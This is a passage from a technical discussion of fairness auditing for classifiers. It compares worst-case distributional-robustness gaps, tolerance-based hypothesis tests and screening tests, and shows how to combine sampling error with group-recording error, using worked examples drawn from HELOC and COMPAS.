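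The theorem's inequality concerns the population that supplied the sample, although the paper presents the guarantee as protection against distribution shift. An auditor who expects the population to change after the audit needs a larger radius. The appendix states that a ball with a suitable radius will probably contain the population distribution. This can't be right as stated, because the ball fixes each cell's share of people at the sample's value, and a random sample almost never has exactly the population's shares.

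### Worst-case and true gaps on HELOC

Ehyaei and colleagues compared worst-case gaps with true gaps on HELOC, dividing applicants into two groups at the median age. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew 1,000 applicants, trained a support vector machine, and calculated its measured and worst-case gaps with $q=2$. They treated its gap on the full data set as the true gap.

The worst-case gap was usually larger than the true gap. The paper doesn't report how often or by how much, and it makes this comparison for only one data set and one type of classifier. Without those figures, the result is weak evidence, because the worst-case gap is never smaller than the measured gap, and an unbiased measured gap would exceed the true gap about half the time anyway.

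The radius is also uncertain, since it is 0.01 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix. In the running example, a radius of 0.01 adds 0.04 to the measured gap. With a fixed classifier and samples of 1,000, this would cover the true gap about 85% of the time. Covering it 95% of the time would take an increase of 0.063, which requires a radius of about 0.013. A radius of 0.001 would add only 0.0004 and give almost no protection.

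For a fixed classifier, an ordinary one-sided confidence limit gives the 0.063 without any distances or radius. DRUNE is more useful when the auditor worries that people's features will change, for example because a lender starts attracting applicants with slightly lower incomes.

### What the certificate leaves out

Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changes in group or label, which they describe as "absolute trust in their values". The certificate therefore covers shifts in features but not misrecorded groups or outcomes, and neither more data nor a larger radius would fix this. In the running example, DRUNE with $q=2$ and a radius of 0.01 gives a worst-case true-positive-rate gap of 0.14. If the recorded group is wrong for 100 of the 2,000 people, the true gap could be 0.30.

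Covering recording errors would take finite prices for group and label changes, as in the earlier Wasserstein sets, and several other changes would follow:

- Sorting would no longer be enough, because each record could change in several ways. The auditor would need the linear program used for those sets, solved for each plausible set of cell sizes.
- Part of the radius would have to stay the same however much data the auditor collected.
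- The finite-sample theorem would need a new proof, since the present one assumes that every record stays in its cell.

The auditor also has to consider feature shifts and wrong groups together, rather than calculate their effects separately and add them up, because correcting someone's group changes which direction of movement across the boundary would widen the gap.

### Testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance

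A worst-case gap is an upper limit. If it is small, the auditor has evidence that the classifier is acceptable, but a large value doesn't show that the classifier is unfair. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, approach the problem from the other side and ask whether the data prove that a gap is too large. The auditor specifies which direction would be harmful and how large a gap $\varepsilon_0$ is tolerable, then tests

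$$H_0:\ 0\le\text{gap}\le\varepsilon_0\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \text{gap}>\varepsilon_0.$$

The certification test uses empirical likelihood, which reweights the observed records to produce a given gap. The more uneven the weights have to be, the less plausible that gap is. The test compares the best fit among tolerable gaps with the best fit among all gaps in the harmful direction. The auditor certifies a violation if the test's lower confidence bound on the gap is above the tolerance. In large samples, the chance of a false certification is 5% when the true gap equals the tolerance and approaches zero when the gap is smaller.

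In the running example, the ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound for the true-positive-rate gap is 0.055, so an auditor could certify a violation of a 0.05 tolerance but not of a 0.06 one. The test by Tang and colleagues assumes that sampling error in the comparison group's rate is negligible. Making that assumption about group 0's rate of 0.70 would raise the bound to 0.071 and overstate the evidence. When both groups come from the same sample, the calculation should include the sampling error in both rates.

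The paper applies the test to COMPAS but, instead of checking equalized odds, compares the share of high-risk defendants who were rearrested. It finds, with 90% confidence, that this share was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. This certifies a violation if the tolerance is one point but not if it is three. An earlier bootstrap audit had a lower bound of 1.87 points. The two bounds may differ partly because the new analysis treats white defendants' rate as known. The labels are arrests, so the test doesn't measure reoffending that didn't lead to an arrest.

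*Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* describes a related test of exact fairness. The test measures how far the data would have to move to reach the nearest fair distribution, and calculates how large that distance could be by chance alone. This gives the kind of cut-off that Taskesen and colleagues left to future research, but it accounts only for sampling error.

### Screening for possible violations

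Tang and colleagues argue that an early screen should put more weight on catching violations, even if it raises more false alarms. Their more sensitive screening test divides a group's records into random pairs. It uses the differences within pairs for a baseline test and the sums of the pairs to estimate the gap. If the estimate is far enough above the tolerance, the test adds evidence from the sums, which usually triggers an alert.

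In large samples, with the paper's settings, the screen flags 5% of groups well within the tolerance and 12.6% of groups exactly at it. The baseline false alarms come entirely from noise, because the difference between two random halves of a group contains no information about that group's gap from another group.

An ordinary one-sided test with a 12.6% error rate would do better than the screen. If a gap is two standard errors above the tolerance, the certification test detects it 64% of the time, the screen 74%, and the ordinary test 80%. The ordinary test also rarely flags groups well within the tolerance. An auditor who wants a more sensitive screen can therefore use an ordinary test and accept a higher error rate.

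Screening many groups at once produces more false alarms. In one simulation, 1,000 people were split among 26 groups, all with gaps exactly at the tolerance. After a standard correction for multiple tests, the certification test flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the sensitive screen flagged at least one in 90%. When half the groups had clear violations, the screen found 58% of the violations and the certification test found 19%. On average, 16% of the screen's flags and 4% of the certification test's flags were false. The screen can help an auditor decide where to collect more data, but it doesn't establish that a group has been treated unfairly.

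The methods answer different questions about the running example:

| Method | Question | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | Which gaps are compatible with the sample if the records are correct? | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| DRUNE, $q=2$, radius 0.01 | How large could the gap become if features shifted? | Up to 0.14 |
| Tolerance test, 5% level | How large a gap can the auditor demonstrate if the records are correct? | At least 0.055 |
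| Recording-error bound, 5% of each positive row | Which gaps are possible if some groups are wrong? | 0 to 0.20 |

### Combining sampling and recording errors

An auditor usually faces both sampling error and recording error, and in simple cases can add them. If the sample gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.15 for the gap between recorded groups in the whole population, and at most 5% of each positive row has the wrong group, the true gap is within 0.10 of the recorded gap. Extending the interval by 0.10 at each end gives a range of −0.05 to 0.25. This range still has 95% confidence, because the bound on recording error holds whatever the recorded gap is.

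With 200,000 people instead of 2,000, the combined range would be about −0.005 to 0.205. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from the records, so the auditor should spend any further money on checking groups instead of enlarging the sample.

For equalized odds, a 97.5% interval for each rate gives joint confidence of at least 95%. The largest equalized-odds gap is then 0.16 with sampling error alone, 0.20 with recording error alone, and 0.26 with both.

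When the recording-error bound comes from a linear program, the auditor can resample the data and solve the program for each sample. The 2.5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 97.5th percentile of the upper bounds give an approximate combined range. This range can be unreliable near the switching points that led Kallus and colleagues to add correction terms.

The error rate may be an estimate. In the earlier example of 200 checked records, the cautious error rate of 8% gave a worst-case true-positive-rate gap of 0.42. Accounting for sampling error in the recorded rates raises this to 0.48. For 95% confidence in that figure, the auditor uses a 97.5% limit for the error rate and a 97.5% interval for the recorded gap.

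The auditor can certify a violation in the same way, except that recording error now lowers the bound. If 5% of each positive row could be wrong, the lower bound falls from 0.055 to below zero, so the auditor can't certify a violation of any tolerance. If only 1% could be wrong, the bound is 0.035, and the auditor can still certify a violation of a 0.03 tolerance. This remains possible until the possible error rate reaches about 1.3%, or roughly six people in each row of 500.
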